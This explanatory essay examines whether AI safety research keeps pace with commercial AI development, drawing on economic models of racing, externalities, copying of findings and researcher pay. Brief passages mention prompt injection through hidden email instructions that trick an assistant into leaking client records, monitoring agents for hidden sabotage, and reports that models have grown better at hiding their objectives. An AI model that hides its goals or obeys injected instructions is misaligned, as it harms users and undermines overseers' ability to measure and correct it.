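# Whether AI safety research can keep pace with commercial AI development

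## What safety research is and what keeping pace would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety research is meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm. A person may misuse a system, for example to break into a hospital's computers, or the system itself may act in ways its developers did not intend. Most of the field now studies large language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can then write, produce software and carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier companies. They sell these models and employ many of the researchers who try to make them safe.

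Making a model more capable earns a company money sooner and more surely than researching how to make it safe, so safety work may lose people and money to product work. Many specialists think safety research is already behind. The second International AI Safety Report, by more than 100 experts, concluded in February 2026 that existing safety practices cannot keep up with the risks, as heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities, deployment and revenues as "rising faster than our ability to measure and manage risks" and calls for research that keeps pace. Whether research is keeping pace depends on what counts as safety research and on what one measures.

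### Safety research and capabilities research

Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems do more, work faster or cost less. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the examples of making language models more efficient and improving reinforcement learning algorithms. Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its many attempts and strengthening whatever led to the high scores.

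Safety research includes mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers examine the numbers a trained model computes between question and answer and try to work out what those numbers represent. It also includes testing for misuse. For example, the AI Security Institute, a research body inside the UK government, studies how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks and how well the built-in protections hold. Another area is alignment, which means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend.

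Some projects are both safety research and commercial development. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and mark the better one. A second program learns from these marks to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers then train the original model to write answers that the second program scores highly. This training can teach a model to refuse a request for help with a weapon, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which is much of the reason language models became worth paying for.

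Anthropic acknowledged that people in the field argue over whether RLHF "really" was safety research, but maintained that it was. Its reasons were that later safety techniques built on RLHF, that more honest models can help with alignment research, and that a safety method that makes models more valuable may persuade developers to invest in other safety methods. Anthropic sells models trained with RLHF, so it has an interest in the answer. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety is stricter and, according to its *Research Projects* page, does no research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. RLHF would be a borderline case at best under that rule.

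*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging a method by how much it improves safety relative to how much it improves general capabilities. It recommends that researchers check this by measuring the method's effect on ordinary performance scores, such as accuracy at recognising images. Capability spillover is the gain in usefulness or power that a piece of safety research also brings. The paper also warns against treating safety and capabilities as opponents, since greater capability can both help and harm safety.

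Researchers also disagree about which harms should count. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues against confining the field to catastrophes or to the methods of safety engineering, because either limit would push aside work that reduces harm. A developer could then claim to be committed to safety while ignoring theoretical or social research that doesn't look like engineering. "Serious harm" is a middle course that includes AI-made images of child abuse as well as a pandemic, but excludes a chatbot's poor restaurant advice.

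Where these boundaries are drawn can change how much safety research gets counted. A company that reclassifies its RLHF team from product to safety can report a much larger safety staff, even though nobody's work has changed. Comparing two figures requires knowing which projects each includes.

### Who pays, and for what

Frontier companies want models that they can sell and that will not cause a disaster, and these aims often align. Casper and colleagues describe worries about reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to the adoption of AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions, so safety work on agents also helps sales. Some companies have obligations beyond profit. Anthropic says in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, that the law requires it to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people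 affected by its conduct, and its public benefit purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly. The description sets no minimum for safety spending.

Philanthropic funders look for work that others leave undone. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the funder's goal as progress on "the most important and neglected problems", so a project that a company would pay for anyway is a poor candidate. Coefficient Giving also encourages the organisations it supports to budget for computing power and for higher salaries, because those organisations compete for talent. It heads the list of donors in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which also names Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation. The OpenAI Foundation is harder to categorise, since it is a charity with a very large financial interest in a frontier company.

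Governments pay mainly for knowledge they can act on. When Britain set up its institute, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gave two reasons for not leaving the work to developers: companies' own safety research follows no common standard of quality, and only governments can run tests that require secret knowledge about national security. The institute has since changed its name and is now part of the Cabinet Office. The nearest American equivalent is the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* at NIST, the national standards agency. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It also has a commercial purpose. When it was still called CAISI, the US Department of Commerce tasked it with enhancing American innovation as well as evaluating it.

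### How safety research moved into companies

Before 2015, only a few nonprofits and university groups worked on AI safety, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit, in December 2015. Donors committed $1 billion, and OpenAI (2015) described its research as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

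By March 2019 OpenAI, then a nonprofit, expected to need billions of dollars for staff and compute, the computing power used to train, run and study AI models. It therefore created a for-profit arm that the nonprofit controlled, and capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment (OpenAI, 2019). The arm had about 100 employees, working on capabilities, safety and policy.

OpenAI launched its first commercial product in 2020. That December, its vice president of research, Dario Amodei, left with a handful of colleagues. In its own account of the departure, OpenAI (2020) said their new project would probably "focus less on product development and more on research". The project became Anthropic, which seven former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*. Anthropic described itself as an AI "safety and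 research" company and had $124 million in funding, according to Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021).

OpenAI and Anthropic are now big businesses. *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company in 2025 and that its foundation kept control. In September 2026, OpenAI put its stock market listing on hold, citing safety, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026). Anthropic filed its prospectus the following month.

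### Inputs, outputs and adequacy

Three yardsticks can show whether safety research is keeping pace, and they need not agree.

Inputs are the people, money and compute that go into safety research. Head counts mislead where many people work part-time, so a better unit is the full-time equivalent, which is one person's full-time work for a year or part-time work that adds up to it. Head counts also miss changes in compute, since a safety team inside a company can lose its compute while keeping all its staff. The Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page says that the expense of running large models keeps many researchers outside industry from advanced safety work, and the centre gives them free use of a cluster of 80 specialised chips. Anthropic made a related argument in 2023 for doing safety research inside a company that builds frontier models: some dangers may appear only in very capable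 systems, and some safety methods work only on large ones. It conceded that such a company risks speeding up the technology it worries about.

The outputs of safety research include techniques that make a model safer and ways of telling how safe it is. The number of papers is a poor measure of either. Scores on safety tests are better, but *Safetywashing* (2024) showed that many of them rise with general capability, so a company can train a larger model and advertise the result as safety progress. The paper recommends looking for differential progress, meaning an advance in safety relative to the advance in capabilities. Measuring that still requires sound tests. *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (FAR.AI, 2026), an account of a meeting of nearly 200 specialists, listed as weaknesses tests run with a fraction of the compute that models use in deployment and benchmarks whose expert graders the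 models have already overtaken.

Adequacy means that the safeguards a model needs exist before anyone uses it, including the developer's own staff, since frontier companies now use AI systems internally to supervise other AI systems. Which safeguards a model needs is partly a matter of judgement. Each company publishes a policy, called a safety framework, on which safeguards it requires before training or releasing more capable models, but outsiders may think the requirements too low.

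Protection can be inadequate even where research has succeeded, because safety methods only help if they are used. Casper and colleagues judge the science of preventing AI-made child abuse images to be comparatively mature; the obstacles are a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that users can remove. They add that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so more research funding alone would not have stopped them. Biological and chemical misuse, by contrast, still requires better methods, since they report that models exceed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks and that people can consistently get around the safeguards.

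### Why a doubled safety staff settles little

Suppose a company employs 1,000 researchers, 50 of them on safety, and two years later employs 2,500, 100 of them on safety. The company can truthfully announce that it has doubled its safety staff, even though safety's share of research staff has fallen from 5% to 4%. If safety staff grow by a factor *g* and all research staff by a factor *h*, the share is multiplied by *g*/*h*, in this case 2/2.5, or 0.8. To hold the share at 5%, the company would have needed 125 safety researchers.

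The table now includes the safeguards and shows two possible versions of the later year, with the same staff in both. All the numbers are invented.

| | At the start | Two years later, version A | Two years later, version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All research staff | 1,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Safety research staff | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Safety share | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Safeguards the newest model needs | 4 | 6 | 10 |
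| Needed safeguards in place before use | 4 | 6 | 7 |

In version A the company has what it needs, despite the smaller share. In version B it lacks three safeguards, despite the larger team and despite having more safeguards than before. If it had hired 200 safety researchers, raising the share to 8%, it might still have lacked one that nobody knew how to build. (Counting safeguards is itself a simplification, since one missing protection against a pandemic weapon may matter more than several others.)

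The staffing figures can't show whether safety research is keeping pace, because they don't measure how hard the problem is. Anthropic's 2023 essay describes a range of possibilities. At the easy end, existing techniques are already largely sufficient. At the hard end, no amount of research can make very advanced AI safe, and the remaining option is not to build it. In between, the outcome depends on how much effort goes into safety. The need for safety work can also jump without warning, faster than any company plans to hire. Casper and colleagues report that new cyber capabilities abruptly raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%.

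Inputs are still worth tracking because they are easier to count than safeguards and can serve as a warning before a harm occurs. If safety's share of them falls, that is a reason to look more closely at what the safety team can no longer do.

### What would count as evidence

If safety's share of staff and compute at frontier companies shrinks over several years, under one fixed definition, that is some evidence that safety is falling behind. Stronger evidence would be safety results that stop improving once researchers allow for general capability, or a growing delay between a new danger and a working defence. The strongest evidence would show that safety measures are inadequate, as when a company releases a model although its own staff or outside testers have found a needed safeguard missing, or weakens its safety framework when a profitable model would fail the test.

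Evidence against the claim would include defences that last longer against equally skilled attackers as models improve, and companies that keep a finished model off the market, at real cost, until a safeguard works and outsiders have checked it. A steady or rising share of inputs going to safety research would be only weak evidence against the claim, for the reasons in the table.

Statements of intent deserve less weight, though some are informative. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says that it will need to "quickly and dramatically improve" its preparedness in security, safeguards, alignment and policy. Anthropic is well placed to judge, and it is admitting that today's preparations will not be enough for the models it expects. This does not show that they are inadequate for the models now on sale.

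Incident counts can also mislead because they don't account for growth in use. Casper and colleagues put the growth in revenue from frontier models at over 400% in a year, more than a fivefold rise. If use grew as fast and incidents only tripled, the rate of harm per use would have fallen. That rate is a fair measure of whether safeguards are improving against ordinary harms such as fraud. It is a poor measure for harms that need to happen only once to be catastrophic, such as the release of an engineered pathogen. For those, the evidence has to come from testing the safeguards beforehand.

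## Why companies seeking profit may do too little safety research

A company can gain from safety research and still do less of it than would be best for everyone. Rivals may copy the results, most of the harm from its AI may fall on other people, caution may put it behind competitors, and product teams may outbid safety teams for staff. Each of these arguments needs its own evidence. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) relied on economic theory and studies of other industries because direct studies of safety investment in AI were lacking. Economists have since published several economic models of AI development, which make the argument more precise but provide few measurements.

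### Findings that rivals can copy

Richard Nelson argued in 1959 that private companies would do too little basic research, which aims more at understanding than at a product. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) made a similar case about invention in general. Research produces information, which is hard to sell. Buyers can't judge what a finding is worth until they have seen it, and by then they don't need to pay for it. The first buyer can also pass the finding on at almost no cost. Patents help only partly, because using a finding tends to reveal it, and staff who change employers take what they know with them. Arrow expected the shortfall to be worst in basic research, since its results are mostly used in other people's research.

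Suppose five AI companies would each gain $8 million from a better way to detect when a model is deceiving its users, and developing the method would cost $20 million. Together the companies would gain $40 million, so the project is worth doing. But a company that paid for it alone would lose $12 million. They could split the cost at $4 million each, but each would gain more if the other four paid and it copied the result.

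Some safety findings are easier to copy than others. Anyone can use a published interpretability method, but a filter that a company has tuned on its own customers' conversations is much less useful to a rival. Arrow's argument implies that companies would rather pay for the filter than for the interpretability method.

Nelson later revised part of his case in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"* (2006). He admitted that he had wrongly assumed nobody could patent basic findings. He had also partly accepted the idea that basic research takes little interest in practical uses, until he studied the history of the transistor. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built an amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Trying to explain why led Shockley to new theory and a Nobel Prize. Much of AI safety is similar, because a company that wants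 to know why its product misbehaves may end up paying for fundamental research.

The economist Nathan Rosenberg's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, as summarised on AcaWiki, gives further reasons why companies fund basic research. Taking part in a research community may be the best way to keep up with it, and in some markets research signals competence to buyers. A company's researchers may also have their own aims.

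Safety research also differs from most industrial research in that a company can benefit when rivals copy its work. If a disaster at one company would ruin sales for the whole industry, each company is safer when the others adopt its safeguards. This gives companies a good reason to publish the safety findings they already have, but a weaker reason to pay for new ones, because they also benefit from research that their rivals pay for.

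Data on who funds which kind of work could test the argument. If Arrow was right, universities, governments and donors should pay for a larger share of basic safety research than of product-specific safeguards, and companies should publish less as their findings become commercially valuable. If companies instead spent years funding open research with no product in view, that would be evidence against him. The number of papers a company publishes would not be enough to decide whether he was right, since a company may publish to attract recruits and still do far less research than the public benefit would justify.

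### Harm that falls on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people other than those who make the decision. Suppose a research project costs $10 million and would cut the chance of a $10 billion harm by one percentage point. The project is worth $100 million to society (1% of $10 billion). A company that cares only about profit and would bear 5% of the harm, through lost sales or lawsuits for example, would gain only $5 million, so it would decline the project. If it would bear 20%, it would gain $20 million and go ahead. In general, such a company goes ahead when *s* × *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *s* is its share of the harm, *p* is the cut in probability, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the project's cost. The break-even share in this example is 10%.

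Even the company that bears 20% may stop too early. If a second $10 million project would cut the chance by a further 0.3 percentage points, it would be worth $30 million to society but only $6 million to the company.

The share of harm a company bears also shrinks for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it is worth. One worth $500 billion would bear at most 5% of a $10 trillion harm, even if a court held it liable for everything. This weakens its incentive to prevent the worst disasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that companies have less reason to invest when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is sexual imagery made of a person without their consent. The victim suffers the psychological and social harm, and may not be a customer of the company whose system made the image.

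Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimated how much society should be willing to pay. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's economic output per American (about $85,000). Jones then accounted for how much spending could reduce the risk, giving no weight to future generations. In most of the scenarios he tried, it was worth spending at least 1% of national output, or about $850 per American, every year for a decade. The amount worth spending averaged above 8% of output across his simulations.

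These numbers are far larger than anything a company could expect to earn by protecting people who will never buy from it. But they depend on how well the spending works, which Jones had to assume. In his baseline, spending a year's national output would remove half of the risk that money can remove. If the risk is low and the spending is ineffective, the best amount to spend can be zero. His paper is good evidence that a successful safety project could have enormous social value, but only weak evidence that a larger budget would produce such a project.

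Companies bear some of the harm from their unsafe products, which can lose them customers and damage their reputation. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) examines how much of this harm companies bear, using an economic model in which one company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots could give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The supplier first decides how much to invest in safety, then bargains with each business over a fee. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

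In this model, the agencies generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because each gains partly by taking business from the others. The supplier may invest too little, because the fee gives it only part of what its safety work is worth to the agencies. Tsoy's formulas give a rough estimate for the case where both sides invest and the agencies pay by subscription. If the supplier captures half the gain and its safety data carry over only moderately well to the agencies' tasks (an exponent of 0.5 in the model), it invests about a quarter of what would be best for the industry.

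Tsoy's result is a serious objection to any claim that markets always neglect safety. It applies to errors that more safety training steadily reduces and that hurt the business using the model. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and his main measure of welfare does not directly include the harm that accidents do to consumers. A company's owners would also suffer in a catastrophe, which gives them a reason for caution, but if they count only their own losses, they leave out nearly all of the harm.

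If the externality argument is right, a company will spend more on preventing harm to its customers than on preventing equal harm to strangers. Its spending will also rise when a new law makes it pay for harm it didn't have to pay for before. To test these predictions, a researcher would need safety budgets from before and after such a law, broken down by type of harm. The researcher would also have to account for how much each harm costs to prevent, since a company may spend little on a harm only because it is cheap to prevent.

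### The race to be first

A company may also neglect safety even if it fears a disaster, because caution could let a rival get ahead. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early model of this, in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. When *μ* is large, capability affects the result more than the choice of safety level does.

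The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is the level of enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care whose AI succeeds, to 1, where it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Take two teams with *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, where neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both begin at a safety level of 0.8, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains about 0.008. It also adds one percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it would have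 won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. Since the gain is larger than the loss, the team cuts its safety, and so does its rival.

As safety falls, winning is worth less because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50%. Each team can then expect a payoff of 0.25. Both could expect 0.5 if they agreed on complete safety and kept to it, but each would be tempted to cheat. With *n* teams and no information about capability, the equilibrium safety level is *μ*/(*e* × *n*), capped at 1.

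The table shows the chance of disaster with enmity at 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *μ* = 1 | 5 teams, *μ* = 1 | 2 teams, *μ* = 4 | 5 teams, *μ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Going from two teams to five raises the risk in every row. More information never lowers the risk in these cases, and often raises it. When all capabilities are public, the leading team takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. For example, at an enmity of 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.1.

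Both patterns have exceptions. With two teams and *μ* = 1, lowering enmity to 0.5 changes the three risks in the first column to 0%, 56% and 42%, so the race is safer when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. Extra teams can also make the race slightly safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against more opponents.

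The model is deliberately simple. Each team chooses once and cannot react to the others, no team earns anything before the end, and the smallest lead guarantees victory. Some of the results change in later models that relax these assumptions.

### How later models revise the race

*To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds. In each round, teams earn money from products in proportion to their speed. A team that skips precautions may be found out and lose its income for that round, so skipping them can cost a team money before anyone wins the race.

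*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft by Emery, Park and Trager (2022), changes the winning rule so that a small lead improves the odds of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Under this rule, publishing everyone's capability is more dangerous than keeping it private only if a small lead almost guarantees a win. Rivals who learn that they are close still cut corners on safety, but those who learn that they are far apart compete less. The draft also considers what happens if the loser's system can cause harm. This makes the race more dangerous, partly because each side can leave the safety work to the other.

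*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) has the model that most closely addresses staff and budgets. In it, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work, and each splits limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total is divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each would expect reaching AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

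Giving each firm more resources can reduce the risk when there are few firms, but raise it when there are many. But having fewer competitors may not be better for every kind of research. In Arrow's analysis of ordinary inventions, a monopolist has less to gain from a new invention than a competitive industry does, because the invention would partly replace profits the monopolist already earns.

Some critics think that companies and governments misjudge their own interests when they race. Dung (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argued that racing is in nobody's self-interest because it greatly raises the risk of catastrophe, may not give the winner a decisive advantage, and is a worse way than cooperation to stop an adversary from gaining one. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, likewise wrote that "going fast is not clearly good, even selfishly". If they are right, better information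 about the risks might slow companies down without a treaty or law. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that firms can keep racing even when they understand that they would all be better off without the race.

Two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh help to explain when companies would hold back. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. In the paper's model, when the risk is low, each of two companies prefers to keep developing whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each would rather stop, provided that the other stops too. Openness helps because a company that stops knows its rival will see this and have reason to follow. If the news travels too slowly, or if each doubts that the other is rational, both may carry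 on until disaster strikes.

In Armstrong and colleagues' 2013 model, by contrast, information made things worse. The results differ because companies in that model learn who is ahead and then make one choice, while those in *Racing to Ruin* see whether a rival has stopped and can respond. Disclosing a lead and disclosing a pause may therefore have opposite effects, and a rule that requires "transparency" could have either effect.

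Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can slow down and speed up again while safety advances at a steady rate. If capabilities get ahead of safety, a disaster may end both companies' profits. Suppose profits grow by 5% a year when both race, and safety advances at 40% of full development speed. Slowing development to the pace of safety would cut profit growth to 2%. If the chance of disaster while racing were constant at more than about 3% a year, both companies would earn more in expectation if they both slowed down. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, that threshold would fall to 1%.

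Faster safety research thus means that a company gives up less by holding back, in addition to any direct effect on preventing accidents. It does not guarantee restraint, because racing can remain an equilibrium in the model even when safety research moves at nearly full speed. Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can hide new capabilities until release, since one can build a large lead before the other reacts.

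Competition can also occasionally delay AI. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) found in *AI Safety and Competition* that companies may release a product too early to gain the advantage of being first, or wait too long to learn from a rival's experiments.

Safety work can set off a race if it reveals how far a company has got. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. This warned people who could fix the software, but also showed competitors what Anthropic had built. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this dilemma as a choice by a company with proof of a danger. The company weighs the benefit of a warning against the cost of preparing it and the damage if a rival speeds up in response. That damage is greater if the company has a valuable lead.

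In an invented example, a company gains 1.4 from publishing a warning about a danger it has found, but half of all warnings cause a rival to speed up. A faster rival does damage of 2 to an advanced company and 1 to a less advanced one. The advanced company therefore publishes only if preparing the warning costs less than 0.4, and the less advanced company only if it costs less than 0.9. If preparation costs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, the advanced company publishes 10% of its dangerous findings and the less advanced one 22.5%.

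In a wide range of cases in Ding's model, paying companies to publish leads them to release more warnings, but rivals also speed up after a larger share of those warnings. Without such payments, a company that publishes only to prevent a shared accident lowers the overall risk, even after accounting for the rival speeding up. Ding's work is a reason to doubt that a company's published warnings are a full record of what it knows.

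Experiments offer a little evidence on how people behave in such races. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game between two companies. In each round, a company can play safe, which moves it one step forward at a cost, or play unsafe, which moves it one and a half steps but raises its own risk of a setback. From the fifth round on, the race has a one-in-five chance of ending after each round, and the company in the lead when it ends wins a prize.

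*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) calculates what self-interested players would do in a race of this kind if each had to be always safe or always unsafe. Both play unsafe if constant unsafe play carries less than a 51.5% risk of losing everything, and both play safe if the risk is above 92.1%. Between those values, either outcome can sustain itself, so a lot depends on what each player expects the other to do. In the experiment itself, falling behind drove players towards unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence about a company with lawyers, customers and thousands of staff, but it suggests examining whether companies also become less safe when they fall behind.

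Most of these models explain skipped precautions and early releases better than they explain research budgets. A company could rush a release and still fund a large research team, or test patiently while doing no new research. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that safety advances at a fixed rate regardless of how much companies spend. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar simplification and leaves investment in safety research to companion work.

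If racing reduces safety work, a rival's unexpected advance should lead companies to shorten their safety testing or move staff and compute from safety to faster development. The effect should be largest at companies that are behind. The argument would be much weaker if those companies tested for as long as the leaders and testing times didn't change in response to rivals' releases. Shorter tests alone would be weak evidence of racing, since a company may have learned to test faster or may be releasing only a minor update.

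### Pay and the choice of work

A company or charity that wants to do safety research has to hire people who could do other work. In *The Allocation of Talent* (1991), Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny argued that the most able people tend to go where ability earns the most, which may not be where it does the most good. Ability earns the most in large markets, where one person's improvement reaches many customers, and in jobs where pay closely follows how much money a worker brings in. AI products fit this description well, since a researcher who makes a popular model slightly cheaper to run saves money on every answer it gives.

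Suppose a researcher would add $3 million a year to a company's revenue on a product team. On a safety team, she would add $1 million and also prevent $10 million of expected harm to outsiders. Her safety work would be worth $11 million to society and her product work $3 million, but a company that cares only about revenue would pay her at most $1 million for the safety work. This gap would exist even if rivals could not copy her findings and companies were not racing each other. It shrinks when safety work also raises revenue, as RLHF did.

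Many researchers care about more than money. Arrow noted that universities, governments and private individuals carried out most basic research, and he stressed motives other than pay. Scott Stern tested this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing job offers made to the same biologist. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research tended to offer lower pay. Comparing offers made to different people would hide this discount, because the best scientists can get both higher pay and more freedom.

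If safety researchers feel the same way about their work, employers can hire them for less than product teams would pay, and the loss of talent will be smaller than the pay gap suggests. But the researcher in the example would have to value safety work at more than $2 million a year to turn down the best product offer, compared with $200,000 if all the sums were a tenth as large. Her commitment may well not grow as fast as the product team's offer, so a boom could draw away people who had resisted smaller offers for years. High pay also attracts newcomers to AI, some of whom may later move into safety, so the number of safety researchers could rise or fall in the long run.

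The best data would be job offers made to the same person, as in Stern's study, with one for safety work and one for capabilities work. Average salaries can mislead because safety and capabilities researchers may differ in skill and experience. The theory predicts that as the pay gap between the two kinds of offer widens, more people will leave safety than enter it, and those with the most marketable skills will be the most likely to leave. If safety teams could keep filling their posts with equally able people as the gap grew, pay would be a poor explanation for any shortage of safety research.

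## Which safety work earns money

Companies do not need outside pressure to do safety research that helps sell their products. To judge whether safety is falling behind, we have to separate that research from safety research that earns no money. Labels such as "alignment" and "interpretability" are too broad to make this distinction because each includes both kinds of research.

### Sorting by what customers notice and what companies keep

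Whether safety work earns money depends mostly on whether customers would notice the result and whether the company could keep its rivals from sharing the benefit.

1. Describe the project by what it will produce. "Interpretability" is too vague to sort, but "a detector that spots personal data inside a model's computations" is specific enough.
2. Suppose the company stopped the work for a year, and ask whether customers would complain, leave or pay less. Contract terms and cancellations after a failure are better evidence than advertising.
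3. Ask what a rival could get free in that year from published papers, departing staff or the product's visible behaviour.
4. Ask at what point customers would stop noticing further improvement.

A company will probably pay for safety work if customers notice the result and the company can keep the benefit. If customers notice but rivals can copy the work, each company has some reason to wait for another to do it. If customers don't notice, a company will pay only when the work helps it in some other way, such as by preventing a lawsuit. Otherwise, the work depends on donors, governments or a company's own sense of duty.

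The fourth step exists because customers see typical behaviour, while safety often depends on rare failures. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that mainstream AI research improves average performance, whereas alignment research has to limit the worst case, so a 99.9% score is less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed. Someone who asks such a model 20 questions a day would see a failure about once every 50 days and might be satisfied, but a company answering a billion questions a day would produce a million failures a day.

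The table applies the questions to five kinds of work and splits three of them because their parts have different answers. The entries are judgements, and a new law or a public scandal could change them.

| Safety work | Would a customer notice? | Could the company keep the benefit? | Likely payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Yes, in most answers | Partly: the method is public, the feedback data are private | The company |
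| Misuse defences that protect the customer | Yes, after an attack | Mostly | The company or the customer |
| Misuse defences that protect outsiders | Mainly when they block a harmless request | Mostly | The company, under legal or public pressure |
| Monitoring agents for ordinary mistakes | Yes | Mostly | The company or the customer |
| Monitoring agents for hidden sabotage | Rarely | Partly | Uncertain |
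| Interpretability tools for one product | Sometimes | Partly | The company or the customer |
| Basic interpretability | No | Hardly | Donors, governments, some companies |
| Risks from models that do not yet exist | No | Hardly | Donors, governments, some companies |

Businesses have more reason to pay for some misuse defences than others. A business wants protection from attackers who hide instructions in an email to trick its AI assistant into revealing client records. It gains almost nothing from a filter that stops a stranger making a pathogen, and notices the filter only when it refuses a harmless biology question. AI companies still restrict dangerous abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI would at first limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, even though it was hoping to impress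 investors. But Anthropic conceded in its prospectus that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that people have got around them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Anthropic also said that its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards may be incomplete as much because the problem is hard as because little money is spent on it.

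Frontier companies also use their own agents, which gives them a reason to invest in safety. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in its S-1 filing that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. A misbehaving agent could damage that work or the training of later models, so Anthropic has a reason to pay for monitoring that no outside customer will see. This incentive is weaker for failures the company can't detect. In the same filing, Anthropic warned that its models have become better at hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result.

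Customers may notice that a company does interpretability research without being able to judge it. Anthropic's *Safety and Security info sheet* for businesses describes the company's teams studying the "inner workings" of models and promises a tool that stays reliable for enterprises. This gives companies much more reason to employ well-known researchers and publish striking results than to spend two years checking whether an interpretability method misses anything.

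Research on future models has no customer at all, and Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, tried to predict which parts of it companies would neglect. They sorted the published safety research of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI by approach, then considered what incentive companies had to pursue each one. Three approaches had few or no papers and little prospect of stronger incentives:

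- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the misbehaviour;
- multi-agent safety, which deals with the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another;
- safety by design, which seeks new kinds of AI that are safe from the outset, for example because a formal proof limits what they can do.

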